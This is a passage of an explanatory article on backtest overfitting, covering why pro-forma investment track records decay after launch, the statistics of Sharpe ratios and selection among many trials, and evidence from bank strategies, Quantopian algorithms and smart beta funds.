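# Backtest overfitting and the decay of track records built from pro-forma history

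## What a pro-forma track record is and why it can mislead

A pro-forma track record is the performance that an investment strategy or forecasting rule would have had before anyone used it. To produce one, someone applies the rule to old data and adds up the results. Banks, index providers and asset managers use these records to market new products, which have no other history. Researchers in other fields test forecasting methods similarly. Performance after launch is usually worse than the pro-forma record.

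The Swiss bank UBS publishes a typical example on the web page for its Innovative Balanced Index, which divides money between US shares, commodities and US government bonds. According to the insurer Athene's product page, *UBS Innovative Balanced Index (UBSIBAL)*, the index resets this mix every month based on readings of US growth and inflation, and targets a volatility (the standard deviation of returns) of 7% a year. Under the heading "Backtested and live performance", UBS reports an annual return of 8.42%, a volatility of 6.57% and a return-to-volatility ratio of 1.28.

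The index went live on 20 March 2023. The monthly returns run from December 2004 to September 2025, so more than 18 of the nearly 21 years behind those headline figures are simulated. UBS states this under every table, but the headline figures combine the two periods. The simulated returns for 2005 to 2022 compound to about 9.5% a year, while the live returns for April 2023 to September 2025 compound to about 0.7% a year. The live period is too short to lower the headline figure by much.

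### The terms

A backtest simulates how a fixed rule would have performed on past data. The pro-forma record is the part of a track record that comes from a backtest, and the live record is the part that accrues after launch. *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (Liu, 2026) defines launch as the date investors could first put money into the strategy. In its sample of 1,726 products from ten financial institutions, the average product has 13.7 years of pro-forma history and 5.6 years of live history. Decay is live performance minus pro-forma performance, so a negative number means the live record is worse.

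Data are in-sample if the designers used them to build or choose the rule, and out-of-sample otherwise. Data from after launch are out-of-sample as long as nobody changes the rule. Data from before launch could be either, depending on what the designers looked at, which outsiders rarely know. For example, *S&P 500 Distance Stabilizer Index Mechanics*, a brochure from S&P Dow Jones Indices, describes an index that cuts exposure to US shares when markets become volatile. S&P launched the index on 12 September 2025 with a history going back to March 1958. The brochure includes a case study of April 2025, a turbulent month five months before launch. The new index would have ended that month 88% invested, against 38% for an older S&P index that also controls volatility. The designers may have fixed the rule before April, or they may have had that month's data when they chose it.

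The same index shows what a trial is. Its rule has seven "timers", each with its own volatility limit and its own window, from 4 to 256 days. Any other set of limits or windows that the designers tested on the old data would count as another trial, whether or not they reported it. They had less freedom than if they had chosen all fourteen numbers separately, because each window is double the last and each limit is about 15% lower than the one before. The brochure does not give the number of trials, which is normal.

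Overfitting means fitting a rule to accidents in past data that will not recur. In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) describe a researcher who knows which trades lost money in the sample and adjusts the parameters until those trades disappear. The resulting rule profits from features of that sample that may be rare elsewhere.

A factor is a source of return that many strategies share. Momentum, for instance, is the tendency of assets that have recently outperformed to keep outperforming, and carry is the income from holding assets that pay more than they cost to finance. A regime is a period in which a factor or forecasting relationship behaves differently from its long-run average.

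The US Securities and Exchange Commission classes backtests as hypothetical performance. In the Federal Register's *Investment Adviser Marketing* (2021), it reasons that an adviser calculates a backtest after the period has ended and can keep changing the strategy or its parameters until the results look attractive. The Commission does not ban backtests, and it accepts that they can help investors understand how a strategy might have behaved. Advisers who advertise a backtest must explain its assumptions and risks and have policies to ensure it suits the likely audience. The Commission expects this to generally keep backtests out of advertising to the mass public.

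### The Sharpe ratio and its margin of error

To compare records, investors need a measure that takes risk into account. The usual one is the Sharpe ratio: the average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. Suppose a strategy returned 7% a year on average while cash paid 3%, and the standard deviation of its excess return was 8% a year. Its Sharpe ratio is (7 − 3)/8 = 0.5. (The 1.28 that UBS reports would be a Sharpe ratio only if the returns were already net of the interest on cash.)

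With returns measured q times a year, the annual figure is

SR = (μ/σ) × √q

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the excess return per period. The √q assumes that the returns in different periods are independent. Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, warns that multiplying a monthly ratio by √12 is not valid in general.

Lo's larger point is that a Sharpe ratio is an estimate, with a sampling error like any other. For independent, normally distributed returns over y years, Bailey and colleagues give its variance, following Lo, as approximately

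(1 + SR²/2q) / y

For the strategy above, with five years of monthly returns, the variance is (1 + 0.25/24)/5, or about 0.20, so the standard error is about 0.45. The SR² term is small at ordinary values of SR, so the standard error is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of years.

The usual 95% interval for the example runs from about −0.4 to 1.4, so five years of unbiased data are not enough to distinguish this strategy from a useless one. It takes sixteen years of data for a measured ratio of 0.5 to be two standard errors above zero. Switching from monthly to daily data does not help, because when the true ratio is near zero the error depends almost entirely on the number of years.

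The UBS index looks less damning in this light. Its ratio of return to volatility fell by about 1.3, from roughly 1.4 before launch to 0.1 after. But the standard error for two and a half live years is 0.63, so the drop is only about two standard errors and could be bad luck. For a product with the average record lengths in Liu's sample, the standard error of the change in Sharpe ratio is about 0.5, which is as large as the ratio itself in the example above. One product's record is therefore almost never enough to establish why it got worse, and the useful evidence comes from hundreds of products together.

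### What goes into a pro-forma result

A pro-forma result is the sum of four parts:

pro-forma result = lasting expected performance + effect of the regime + chance, inflated by selection + costs and data errors left out

The lasting part is what the rule earns on average over the long run. The investor wants to buy this part, and it carries over into the live record, although it can shrink once other people start using the same rule.

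The regime part can inflate a record even when the designers did nothing wrong. If momentum had an exceptional five years, every momentum strategy, even a mediocre one, has a good five-year backtest. After launch, the regime part should drift back towards zero on average, though a good regime can last for years and a bad one can follow it. Liu cites earlier research by Célérier and Vallée, which found that providers tended to launch products after unusually favourable conditions. This makes the regime part positive for the typical new product, and its disappearance after launch looks like decay.

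People test more than one rule and report the good results. A result reported because it was the best of several is too high on average. This is selection bias, and with enough trials it can produce an excellent record from rules with no merit. If each person tested one fixed rule and reported every result, the effects of chance would average out to zero.

There is also a way for chance to inflate a backtest when the researcher tries only one rule. Jacquier, Muhle-Karbe and Mulligan (2025), in *In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratios for Linear Predictive Models*, work it out for rules whose coefficients come from a regression on the same data. Their argument is easiest to follow with one asset and one signal, s. Next month's return is bs plus noise. The researcher does not know b and estimates it as b + e, where e is the estimation error. The strategy then holds an amount (b + e)s of the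 asset, and its profit is

(b + e)s × (bs + noise) = bs × (bs + noise) + es × bs + es × noise

Jacquier and colleagues call the three terms on the right truth, misestimation and overfitting. The truth term is what the researcher would have earned knowing b, and it remains in new data. Misestimation averages zero in both old and new data, because e is as likely to be positive as negative. In the old data, the noise in the returns caused the error e, so the two are correlated. With an ordinary least-squares fit, the overfitting term summed over the sample therefore equals e² times the sum of s², which is never negative. In new data the noise is unrelated to e, so the overfitting term averages zero and that part of the profit disappears.

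The error still does harm after launch because the wrong positions add risk without adding return, so the live Sharpe ratio tends to fall below even the true one. In a simulation of commodity futures with many coefficients to estimate, Jacquier and colleagues found that a strategy with a ten-year backtest could be expected to keep only 30% of its in-sample Sharpe ratio. A haircut is the reduction an investor applies to a pro-forma result to estimate live performance. Jacquier and colleagues cite a common rule of thumb of 50%, but argue for setting the haircut case by case, with a bigger cut for complicated rules, short backtests and low true Sharpe ratios.

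Costs and data errors make up the rest. S&P Dow Jones Indices warns in its general disclosures that its backtests involve hindsight and may favour companies that survived. It may also relax its rules on company size and liquidity to fill out the simulated history. For some indices, it lacks early data on companies' environmental and social records, so it may apply the earliest available figure to all previous years. A company with no involvement in some business today is then treated as never having had any. Index returns also leave out fund fees. In S&P's illustration, a 10% gain becomes 8.35% after a 1.5% fee.

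After launch, hindsight errors stop because the data arrive as events happen, and investors start paying fees. But the published live record may not include those fees. S&P's live index values leave them out too, and Liu's data are gross of transaction costs throughout. Comparisons of pro-forma and live returns using such data miss most of the effect of costs, so investors do worse than the measured decay suggests.

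### Regression to the mean

Decay can appear even when the data are clean, the market is unchanged and nobody has overfitted anything, because choosing among noisy results is enough to cause it.

Suppose a hundred strategies have true Sharpe ratios that average 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Each has a backtest of six and a quarter years, so the noise in each measured ratio has a standard deviation of 1/√6.25 = 0.4. The variances of independent sources add, so the measured ratios have a standard deviation of √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. Only 0.09/0.25, or 36%, of the variance in the measured ratios reflects real differences between strategies.

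Now suppose that the best of the hundred has a measured ratio of 1.5, which is 1.2 above the average. If true ratios and noise both follow a bell curve, the best guess at its true ratio keeps 36% of that lead:

0.3 + 0.36 × 1.2 = 0.73

Over the next six years this strategy should show a ratio of about 0.73, half its backtested ratio. It is still good, and probably better than most of the others. By the same arithmetic, a strategy that measured −0.9 should improve to about −0.13. The average over all hundred stays at 0.3, so the decay appears only when someone selects the strategies with the best backtests, as people selling investment products do.

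The size of the effect depends on how much strategies really differ and how long the backtests are. *Post-Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* (Pav, 2026) uses the same model, in which a measured ratio equals the true ratio plus noise. The standard deviation of the noise, in annual terms, falls from about 1.0 for a one-year backtest to about 0.3 for a ten-year one, a range of lengths Pav describes as fairly common. In the example, a one-year backtest would cut the share of variance due to real differences from 36% to about 8%, and the ranking would be nearly all luck. With 25 years, the share would rise to 69%.

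### The question for the evidence

Very different mixtures of the four parts can produce the same record. If a product has a pro-forma Sharpe ratio of 1.2 and a live one of 0.4, the missing 0.8 could be due to a good regime that ended, the luck of the best of fifty trials, or both equally. If the regime ended, the product may have done no worse than its rivals and could recover when its factor does, but if the 0.8 was luck, there is nothing to recover.

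Researchers disagree about which cause is typical. Liu concludes that the backtests of bank products mostly reflect the factor regime before launch. Falck and colleagues, in a 2022 study that Liu cites as the closest to his own subject, attribute most of the decline in the performance of published trading strategies to overfitting. The two studies cover different kinds of strategy, so both could be right. Investors need to know how much of the gap between pro-forma and live performance comes from each cause, because discounting a backtest for the number of trials does not correct for the regime, and comparing a product with its rivals does not remove the effect of luck.

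## How searching for the best backtest creates a record without skill

The luck of the best trial is the easiest part of a pro-forma result to study on paper. *Reproducibility and statistical overfitting in quantitative finance* (Bailey, 2015) illustrates it with a fraud. A financial adviser writes to 10,240 people, telling half that a certain stock will go up next month and half that it will go down. A month later the adviser drops the 5,120 people who got the wrong forecast, divides the others in the same way and writes again. After ten months, ten people have received ten correct forecasts in a row. They may well trust the adviser with their savings, because they don't know about the other 10,230. Bailey asks why it is any different to market the best of millions of computer trials without mentioning the rest.

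In their 2014 paper, Bailey and colleagues write that most people who sell overfit strategies probably believe in their backtests. Picking the best of many backtests inflates the record by the same amount whether or not the seller intends to deceive.

### The best of N worthless rules

Suppose a researcher tests N rules on y years of data. None of the rules has any skill, so every true Sharpe ratio is zero, and the results are independent. Each measured ratio is then a draw from a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√y, which is 1 for one year of data. The researcher reports only the highest of the N ratios.

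Bailey and colleagues find the expected value of that maximum with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest of many draws. Write Z⁻¹[p] for the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. On average, one draw in N exceeds the level Z⁻¹[1 − 1/N], so the largest of N draws should land somewhere near it. For large N, the distance between the maximum and this level follows a known curve, the Gumbel distribution. The mean of that curve is the Euler–Mascheroni constant γ, about 0.577, and its unit of length is the gap between the first level and a higher one, Z⁻¹[1 − 1/(Ne)], which one draw in 2.718 × N exceeds. The expected maximum is the first level plus γ times the gap:

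E[max] ≈ (1 − γ) Z⁻¹[1 − 1/N] + γ Z⁻¹[1 − 1/(Ne)]

For ten trials the two levels are 1.28 and 1.79, and 1.28 + 0.577 × 0.51 = 1.57. A researcher who tries ten worthless rules on one year of data should therefore expect the best of them to show a Sharpe ratio of about 1.57. (The exact figure is 1.54, as the approximation runs slightly high when N is small.)

The expected maximum is always below √(2 ln N), which grows very slowly. On one year of data it is about 1.6 for ten trials, 2.5 for a hundred, 3.3 for a thousand and 4.9 for a million, so the first few trials raise it the most. Even simple rules can produce many trials. Bailey and colleagues point out that a strategy with only seven on/off settings has 128 versions. If the versions were independent, the best would have an expected ratio above 2.6.

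### How long a backtest has to be

Longer backtests shrink the noise in every trial, and the expected best result falls to E[max]/√y. Bailey and colleagues turn this around to ask how many years of data it takes to bring the expected best of N worthless rules down to some target ratio, SR*. They call the answer the minimum backtest length:

minimum backtest length ≈ (E[max] / SR*)² < 2 ln N / SR*²

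For seven trials E[max] is 1.39, and dividing by √2 gives 0.98. For 45 trials it is 2.24, and dividing by √5 gives 1.00. So seven worthless rules tested on two years of data, or 45 tested on five years, should produce a best Sharpe ratio of about 1. The simpler expression on the right is easy to remember but loose, and gives 3.9 years in the first case and 7.6 in the second.

The minimum backtest length provides less safety than its name may suggest. Bailey and colleagues write that anyone who tries more than 45 independent configurations on five years of data is "almost guaranteed" to find a ratio of 1. The chance that at least one of 45 worthless rules reaches 1 is actually about 44%, and it takes around 235 trials to raise it to 95%. A 44% chance of being fooled is still far too high for a test, and lowering it to 5% with 45 trials would take more than nine years of data. Bailey and colleagues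 say that the minimum length is necessary but not sufficient, and they leave a sharper measure to a companion paper, *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (2014).

The formula also implies a limit to what luck can explain. Over 13.7 years, the average length of the pro-forma histories in Liu's sample of bank products, the best of 100 independent worthless rules has an expected Sharpe ratio of 0.68. Raising that to 1 would take about 5,000 rules. If a bank's backtest shows 1.2 over such a period, then either the bank tried an enormous number of independent rules, or something besides selection raised the result, such as a favorable market regime or real skill.

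### Trials that resemble each other

The calculation requires the number of independent trials, but real trials are seldom independent. A rule that compares today's price with its 50-day average will hold the same position on nearly every day as one that uses a 51-day average, so testing both counts as little more than one independent trial.

To see how much this matters, suppose that every pair of trials has the same correlation ρ. On one year of data, each measured ratio of a worthless rule is then

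√ρ × shared luck + √(1 − ρ) × own luck

where the two kinds of luck are independent and have a standard deviation of 1. All the trials get the same shared luck, so it has no influence on which of them wins, and it averages zero over many samples. Only the differences in their own luck are left for the search to exploit, and the expected best becomes √(1 − ρ) × E[max]. With 100 trials and a correlation of 0.75, it is half of 2.53, or 1.27. Six independent trials would do about as well.

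Pav (2019), in *Conditional inference on the asset with maximum Sharpe ratio*, derives the general version of this from Slepian's lemma. If the correlations among normal variables rise while their means and variances stay the same, their maximum is less likely to be high. Pav notes in the 2026 paper that when the correlation is near 1, every trial has the same error, so the rule with the best backtest is the best rule and selection adds no bias. That shared error can still be large in any one sample, as it is in a good regime.

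Bailey and colleagues suggest estimating the number of independent trials with principal component analysis, which finds how many separate patterns account for most of the variation in a set of series. Even the raw count of trials depends on how the researcher picks the winner. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026), a review of how researchers backtest automated trading agents, gives an example with four prompts and three memory settings, which make 12 configurations, each run five times for a total of 60 runs. A researcher who picks the configuration with the best average over its five runs is choosing among 12 candidates, and among more than 12 if they pick the best single run instead.

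Dependence between trials can also make a search inflate the best result more than the same number of independent trials would, if the researcher uses each result to decide what to try next. In the example with seven on/off settings, suppose that each setting moves the measured ratio up or down by a random amount, that these effects add together, and that the ratio for any single combination has a standard deviation of 1. A researcher can flip one setting at a time and keep every flip that helps. After eight tests, this researcher has the best of all 128 combinations, with an expected ratio of 2.1, compared with 1.5 from the formula for eight independent trials.

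*MadEvolve* (2026) describes an automated search in which language models repeatedly rewrite a trading system, with each version building on earlier ones. The paper compares the results with a ceiling based on √(2 ln K) for K independent versions, while acknowledging that the versions are not independent. The ceiling is a useful yardstick for an adaptive search, but the search could exceed it without finding any skill.

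### A seasonal rule found in random prices

Bailey and colleagues give a worked example of a kind of rule that hedge funds like, in which the investor buys or sells at the same point in every month. It has four parameters: the business day on which to enter (1 to 22), the number of days to hold (1 to 20), the loss at which to get out early, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. They count 8,800 combinations. (That is right for ten stop-loss levels. The range they list, from 0 to 10, has eleven and would make 9,680.)

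They then ran all the combinations on 1,000 days of prices, about four years, generated by a random walk, so there was no seasonal pattern to find. The best rule was to buy on the eleventh business day, hold for four days, and sell early if the loss reached one unit of volatility. This rule had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.27.

A standard test makes this result look conclusive. The probabilistic Sharpe ratio measures how many standard errors a result is from zero, adjusting for returns that do not follow a bell curve. The seasonal rule scored 2.83, and a single worthless rule has only about a 0.23% chance of scoring higher than that by luck. But the researcher tested 8,800 rules, so even if all of them were worthless, about 20 on average would score above 2.83. The test is meaningful only for a rule chosen in advance, not for the winner of a search. *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and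 López de Prado, 2014) modifies the test to account for the number of trials.

The example also shows the effect of correlation between trials. If the 8,800 trials had been independent, the expected best Sharpe ratio on four years of data would be about 1.9. The actual best, 1.27, is about what 100 independent trials would produce. This estimate is rough because it comes from a single random series, but it is plausible, since entering on day 11 and holding for four days overlaps heavily with entering on day 10 and holding for five.

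Bailey and colleagues warn that when a seasonal rule stops working, its promoters can say that the market discovered the pattern and traded it away. That explanation would be wrong for the random series, which never contained a pattern.

The group later put a version of the experiment online. *Backtest overfitting in financial markets* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2016) describes an example in which the best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.59 on the random prices used to choose it and −0.18 on new ones. A second program, which builds forecasting equations from a random series' own past values, tends to reach even higher ratios because such equations offer many more independent versions to try. In a run on real prices from Bailey's 2015 talk, the best seasonal rule for the S&P 500 had a ratio of 1.04 in 1960–1980 and 0.07 in 1980–2013.

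### Does a good overfit backtest predict losses?

In the cases so far, a lucky backtest is followed at worst by mediocre live results. The winner's true Sharpe ratio is zero, so its live ratio should be around zero too. Bailey and colleagues confirm this with a simulation. They generate random walks with no trend, split each in half, and pick the walk with the best first half. The winners' Sharpe ratios range from 1.2 to 2.6 in the first half, centred on about 1.7, and from −1.5 to 1.5 in the second, centred on zero.

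Bailey and colleagues state in the published abstract that under "memory effects" overfitting leads to negative expected returns out of sample. In the paper itself, they argue that the familiar disclaimer, that past performance does not indicate future results, is too optimistic, because good backtested performance is a sign of losses to come if an adviser has not controlled for overfitting. They call the mechanism a compensation effect and support it with two simulations.

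One of them uses the same random walks, except that Bailey and colleagues subtract each path's average step over the whole period from every step of that path, so that every path has an overall mean of zero. The relationship between the halves then becomes strongly negative, and the paths with the best first halves have the worst second halves.

This follows from the subtraction alone. When the two halves are equally long,

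first-half mean + second-half mean = 2 × overall mean

and the overall mean is zero by construction. A path that gained 30 points in its first half has to lose 30 in its second. Picking the best first half is the same act as picking the worst second half. Bailey and colleagues prove a proposition to this effect for any two configurations with equal overall means and equal volatility, and the proof consists of rearranging this sum. Even the prediction of losses depends on having set the mean to zero. If every path had to average a Sharpe ratio of 1 over the whole period, at constant volatility, a first half of 1.7 would come before a second half of 0.3, which is disappointing but still a gain.

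Nothing in a market enforces such a constraint. A worthless strategy that was lucky in the first half of a period does not have to lose its gains in the second, and expecting it to do so is the gambler's fallacy. The constraint can matter when somebody splits old data in two. If all the candidate rules have similar results over the full history, a rule that did well in one half must have done badly in the other, so a test on the second half will be harsher than live trading would be.

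The other simulation does not force the halves to cancel exactly. It lets cumulative profit, m, revert to a fixed level:

mₜ = 0.995 × mₜ₋₁ + random shock

At each step, the strategy tends to lose 0.5% of its accumulated profit. Half of any gain disappears in about 138 steps (ln 2 / −ln 0.995). Over the 500 steps of the second half, the strategy should lose 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or 92%, of the profit it had at the halfway point. So the strategies that do best in the first half again do worst in the second, but here only on average.

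In this simulation, total profit reverts, so earlier gains disappear. Reversion to the mean in performance usually refers to returns. A strategy that made 15% a year when its long-run average is 5% should go back to making about 5%, and the investor keeps the earlier gains. No strategy with a lasting positive return can lose its gains as the simulated one does, because its cumulative profit keeps growing.

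A strategy that behaved like that would also be very easy to exploit, and other traders would presumably notice. In the paper's units, with 1,000 observations a year, betting against it whenever its cumulative profit was one standard deviation above its normal level would have a Sharpe ratio of about 1.6 before costs.

To support the assumption, Bailey and colleagues write that "such serial correlation" (correlation between a series and its own past values) is present in the performance of most hedge fund strategies. Hedge fund returns are serially correlated, but in the opposite direction. Getmansky, Lo and Makarov (2004), in *An Econometric Model of Serial Correlation and Illiquidity in Hedge-Fund Returns*, conclude that the most likely cause is illiquidity. Many funds own assets that rarely trade and have no up-to-date market price, so reported returns are smoother than the true ones.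 If such an asset gains value in March, part of the gain may not appear until the fund's April return. This makes the correlation between neighbouring months positive, so a fund with a strong record up to March should, if anything, start April slightly ahead.

In the simulation, neighbouring returns have a correlation of −0.0025, which is too small to notice in real data. But the negative correlation persists over hundreds of steps, and together these correlations cancel nearly all of the profit. The hedge fund evidence therefore does not support this model.

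That does not rule out reversals. Bailey and colleagues list several possible causes, including crowded trades, bursting bubbles and investors withdrawing money. A strategy that profited because its shares became expensive relative to earnings may well lose some of that profit when they become cheap again. Live records are needed to measure how often this happens, because a simulation that assumes reversals cannot show how common they are.

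The results in the group's own examples look closer to zero than to losses. The −0.18 on new random prices has a standard error of about 0.5, if the new sample covers about four years like the old one. The seasonal rule for the S&P 500 had 33 years to lose its earlier gains, but its ratio over that period was 0.07, with a standard error of about 0.17. One rule is very weak evidence, but the result is what we would expect from selection alone. A worthless rule does lose money on average after trading costs, because its average return before costs is zero.

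### When some of the trials have skill

A search in which every rule is worthless is the worst case. Bailey and colleagues suspect that most backtests beating the market by a wide margin mix a valid insight with some overfitting. The question is then how much of the winning rule's result is real.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied the same problem for business decisions, in which a manager picks the option with the highest estimated value. They simulated three options whose true values are evenly spaced, with estimation errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The original figures for how far the chosen option falls short of its estimate contained a programming error, which Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, put right. The corrected shortfall is considerably larger:

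| Gap between true values | Chance of picking the best option | Average overestimate of the chosen option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

Suppose three strategies have true Sharpe ratios of 0, 0.5 and 1, and each has a four-year backtest. The standard error of each backtested ratio is 0.5, which equals the gap between neighbouring strategies. A researcher who picks the best backtest will pick the best strategy 73% of the time, and will overestimate the chosen strategy's ratio by 0.27 on average. The researcher is right to choose that strategy, but should expect its true ratio to be lower than its backtest shows.

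A larger search works the same way. Suppose that a researcher runs 100 independent trials on four years of data, and that the true Sharpe ratios follow a bell curve with a mean of zero. The expected maximum for 100 draws is 2.53 standard deviations, and the measured ratios have a variance equal to the variance of true skill plus 0.25 for noise. The winner's lead divides between skill and luck in proportion to those two variances:

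| Standard deviation of true ratios | Winner's expected backtest | Winner's expected true ratio | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.27 | 0 | 1.27 |
| 0.3 | 1.48 | 0.39 | 1.09 |
| 0.6 | 1.98 | 1.17 | 0.81 |
| 1.0 | 2.83 | 2.26 | 0.57 |

In the last three rows the search is worth doing. When true ratios have a standard deviation of 0.6, a rule picked at random has an expected true ratio of zero, while the winner's is 1.17. Selection still adds 0.81 to the winner's backtest. But an investor cannot correct every result by subtracting the luck of a worthless search. In the 0.6 row that would leave 1.98 − 1.27 = 0.71, well below the true 1.17. Pav's simulations show the same downward bias when true ratios follow a bell curve.

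*VST* (2026) describes a real search that seems to fit this pattern. Software agents proposed 852 portfolios, and 47 of them had development-period Sharpe ratios above the expected maximum for 852 independent portfolios without skill. If that benchmark was right, chance alone would have put fewer than one portfolio above it on average. The top 20 had ratios between 1.50 and 1.98 in the development period, but their median on later held-out data was 0.71. These portfolios apparently had some merit, but the backtests made them look more than twice as good as they were. A change in market conditions may account for some of the fall.

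The strategy with the best backtest is the best choice only when the candidates' results are about equally noisy. Suppose that true Sharpe ratios have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3. One strategy shows a ratio of 1.5 over one year, and another shows 1.0 over ten years. The one-year record has a noise variance of 1, so the best estimate of its true ratio is 1.5 × 0.09/1.09, or 0.12. The ten-year record has a noise variance of 0.1, so its best estimate is 1.0 × 0.09/0.19, or 0.47. Choosing the higher backtest would mean choosing the strategy with the lower expected ratio. This risk is common in searches that mix old and new data series, or simple and complicated rules.

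Even a correct choice can lose money if the investor takes the backtest at face value. Bailey and colleagues warn that investors who believe an inflated Sharpe ratio often borrow too much. Under the Kelly rule, a standard formula for maximising long-run growth, the right amount of risk is proportional to the Sharpe ratio, and long-run growth falls below the return on cash for anyone who takes more than twice that amount. In the 0.3 row of the table, the backtest ratio is 1.48 and the true one is 0.39. An investor who trusted the backtest would take nearly four times the right amount of risk and would probably lose most of the money, even though the strategy has real skill.

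## Investment products before and after launch

Simulations with random prices show how far a search could inflate a backtest, but not how much the designers of real investment products search or how much merit their chosen rules have. To find out, researchers compare the backtests and live records of products that have both.

In 2012, the fund company Vanguard published an early comparison of backfilled and live returns for indexes behind exchange-traded funds (ETFs). Providers often use a backtest to fill in the years before an index was created. According to ThinkAdvisor's *ETF Buyers, Beware of Back-Filled Indexes*, Vanguard examined 370 indexes that had at least six months of backfilled data and six months of live data between 2000 and 2011. In the backfilled data, 87% of the indexes beat the US stock market, compared with 51% after going live, which is about what chance would produce.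 The average index beat the market by 10.31% a year over five backfilled years and trailed it by 0.93% a year over the five years after it went live.

That gap of 11 percentage points a year is far larger than any reported in later studies of indexes. Vanguard measured performance against the whole US market, so an index of small companies, for example, would look good whenever small companies did well. Vanguard also had a commercial interest in the result because it sells cheap funds that track the whole market.

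### The drop in risk-adjusted returns

Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez (2017) compared Sharpe ratios instead of returns. They studied "alternative beta" strategies, which investment banks sell to institutions. These strategies follow fixed rules to capture factors such as value, momentum and carry. The study kept 215 strategies that were distinct and had enough data, out of about 3,000 in a database, according to Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017). The returns run from January 1990 to March 2015, averaging 10.7 years of backtest and 4.6 years of live record.

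LeCompte's *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products* reports a median Sharpe ratio of 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 after launch. The median strategy lost 73% of its backtested ratio. The loss was largest for currency strategies, but it was at least 50% in every asset class, so the common practice of halving a backtested ratio would have left it too high.

If the backtests had been unbiased, about half of the strategies should have matched or beaten them, but only 18 of the 215 did. Another 65 had a negative live Sharpe ratio, though chance could explain most of these. A Sharpe ratio measured over 4.6 years has a standard error of about 0.47, so even if every strategy had a true ratio of 0.31, about 54 would be expected to show a negative one. The typical bank strategy seems to have had some merit after launch, but only about a quarter of what its backtest showed.

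Strategies with small positive Sharpe ratios can still be useful in combination. In a 2019 follow-up, Suhonen and Lennkh studied the live records of 349 strategies from 2008 to 2017. LeCompte, in *Alternative Beta Live*, gives an average excess return of 0.80% a year and a Sharpe ratio of 0.88. Those figures imply a volatility of only 0.9% a year, so they presumably describe a portfolio of all the strategies. In a large portfolio of equally volatile strategies, most of the independent risk cancels out, and the portfolio's ratio is roughly the individual ratio divided by the square root of the average correlation. Strategies with a ratio of 0.31 and an average correlation of 0.12 would give 0.31/√0.12, or about 0.9, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict. The equity strategies did much worse, with a ratio of 0.21.

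The 2017 study also found that Sharpe ratios fell further for more complex strategies. The percentage loss for the most complex strategies exceeded that for the simplest by over 30 percentage points, according to the published abstract quoted in Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies*. Selection would produce this pattern, because a rule with more filters and parameters has more versions to try. But complexity is only a proxy for the number of trials, because outsiders don't know how many versions the banks tested.

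Some of the strategies also lost the factor exposure they were designed to have. In the backtests, the equity value strategies had a clear positive exposure to the value factor, meaning that they tended to make money when cheap shares beat expensive ones. After launch, their exposure was slightly negative and statistically insignificant. A bad period for value could explain poor returns, but not why the strategies stopped moving with value. The currency carry and equity volatility strategies kept their exposures.

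### Whether a better backtest identifies a better strategy

*All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki and colleagues, 2016) tested whether backtests can rank strategies by their later performance. It compared the backtests of 888 algorithms from Quantopian, a website where members of the public wrote and tested trading algorithms, with the algorithms' performance on at least six months of later data. The backtest Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later results. Volatility, maximum drawdown (the largest fall from a peak) and whether the algorithm hedged its positions were better predictors. A machine-learning model that combined many features of the backtests explained 17% of the variation among algorithms that were not used to train it.

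The 2.5% looks devastating, but six months is a very short time. The standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio measured over half a year is 1/√0.5, or 1.41. Suppose that true ratios have a standard deviation of 0.3 and that every algorithm has an honest four-year backtest, with no selection at all. The share of later variation that the backtest can explain is then the product of two fractions, one for how much of the variation in each period is real:

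0.09/(0.09 + 0.25) × 0.09/(0.09 + 2) = 0.26 × 0.043 = 1.1%

With a standard deviation of 0.6, the same calculation gives 9%. So a result below 2.5% could come from overfitting or from honest backtests of strategies that don't differ very much. The later period was at least six months, and a longer one would raise both figures somewhat.

Quantopian also recorded how many backtests each author had run. Wiecki and colleagues found that the more backtests an author had run on an algorithm, the further its later performance fell short of its backtested results. This is stronger evidence for overfitting than the weak correlation or the evidence on complexity, because the number of backtests is close to a count of trials.

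### Testing the explanations on smart beta funds

In *The Smart Beta Mirage*, Huang, Song and Xiang (2024) go furthest in testing why performance falls. A smart beta ETF tracks an index that departs from the usual weighting by market value, for instance by favouring shares that are cheap or have low volatility. By 2018, US equity funds of this kind held about $700 billion.

Huang and colleagues collected 238 US funds that opened between 2000 and 2018, and followed their indexes to the end of 2019. The average index had about 13 years of returns before its fund listed and six years after. They measured performance by alpha, the return left over after allowing for exposure to the market:

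alpha = index return above cash − β × market return above cash

where β is the amount the index tends to move when the market moves by 1%.

The average index had an alpha of 2.77% a year before listing and −0.44% after, a fall of 3.22 points that is 4.6 standard errors from zero. A separate regression that allows for many indexes having good and bad months together gives a similar fall, at 3.1 standard errors. Measured against a fund that tracks the S&P 500, alpha went from 3.07% to −0.87%, and the smart beta funds themselves, after fees and trading costs, trailed that fund by 1.43% a year. Another 77 funds in Europe, the UK, Canada and Australia followed indexes that beat their regional markets by 3.02% a year before listing and trailed them by 0.15% after.

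**Weaker factors.** Returns to value, momentum and other factors may have shrunk over time, which would hurt every fund that relies on them. To test this, Huang and colleagues compared each index with the oldest index of the same theme, such as the Russell 1000 Value Index for value. The average index outperformed the older one by 2.74% a year before listing and trailed it by 0.93% a year after. When they used factors from academic research as the benchmark instead, the average excess return fell by 2.81 percentage points. A general decline in value or momentum should have affected the older index too, so it cannot explain much of the drop.

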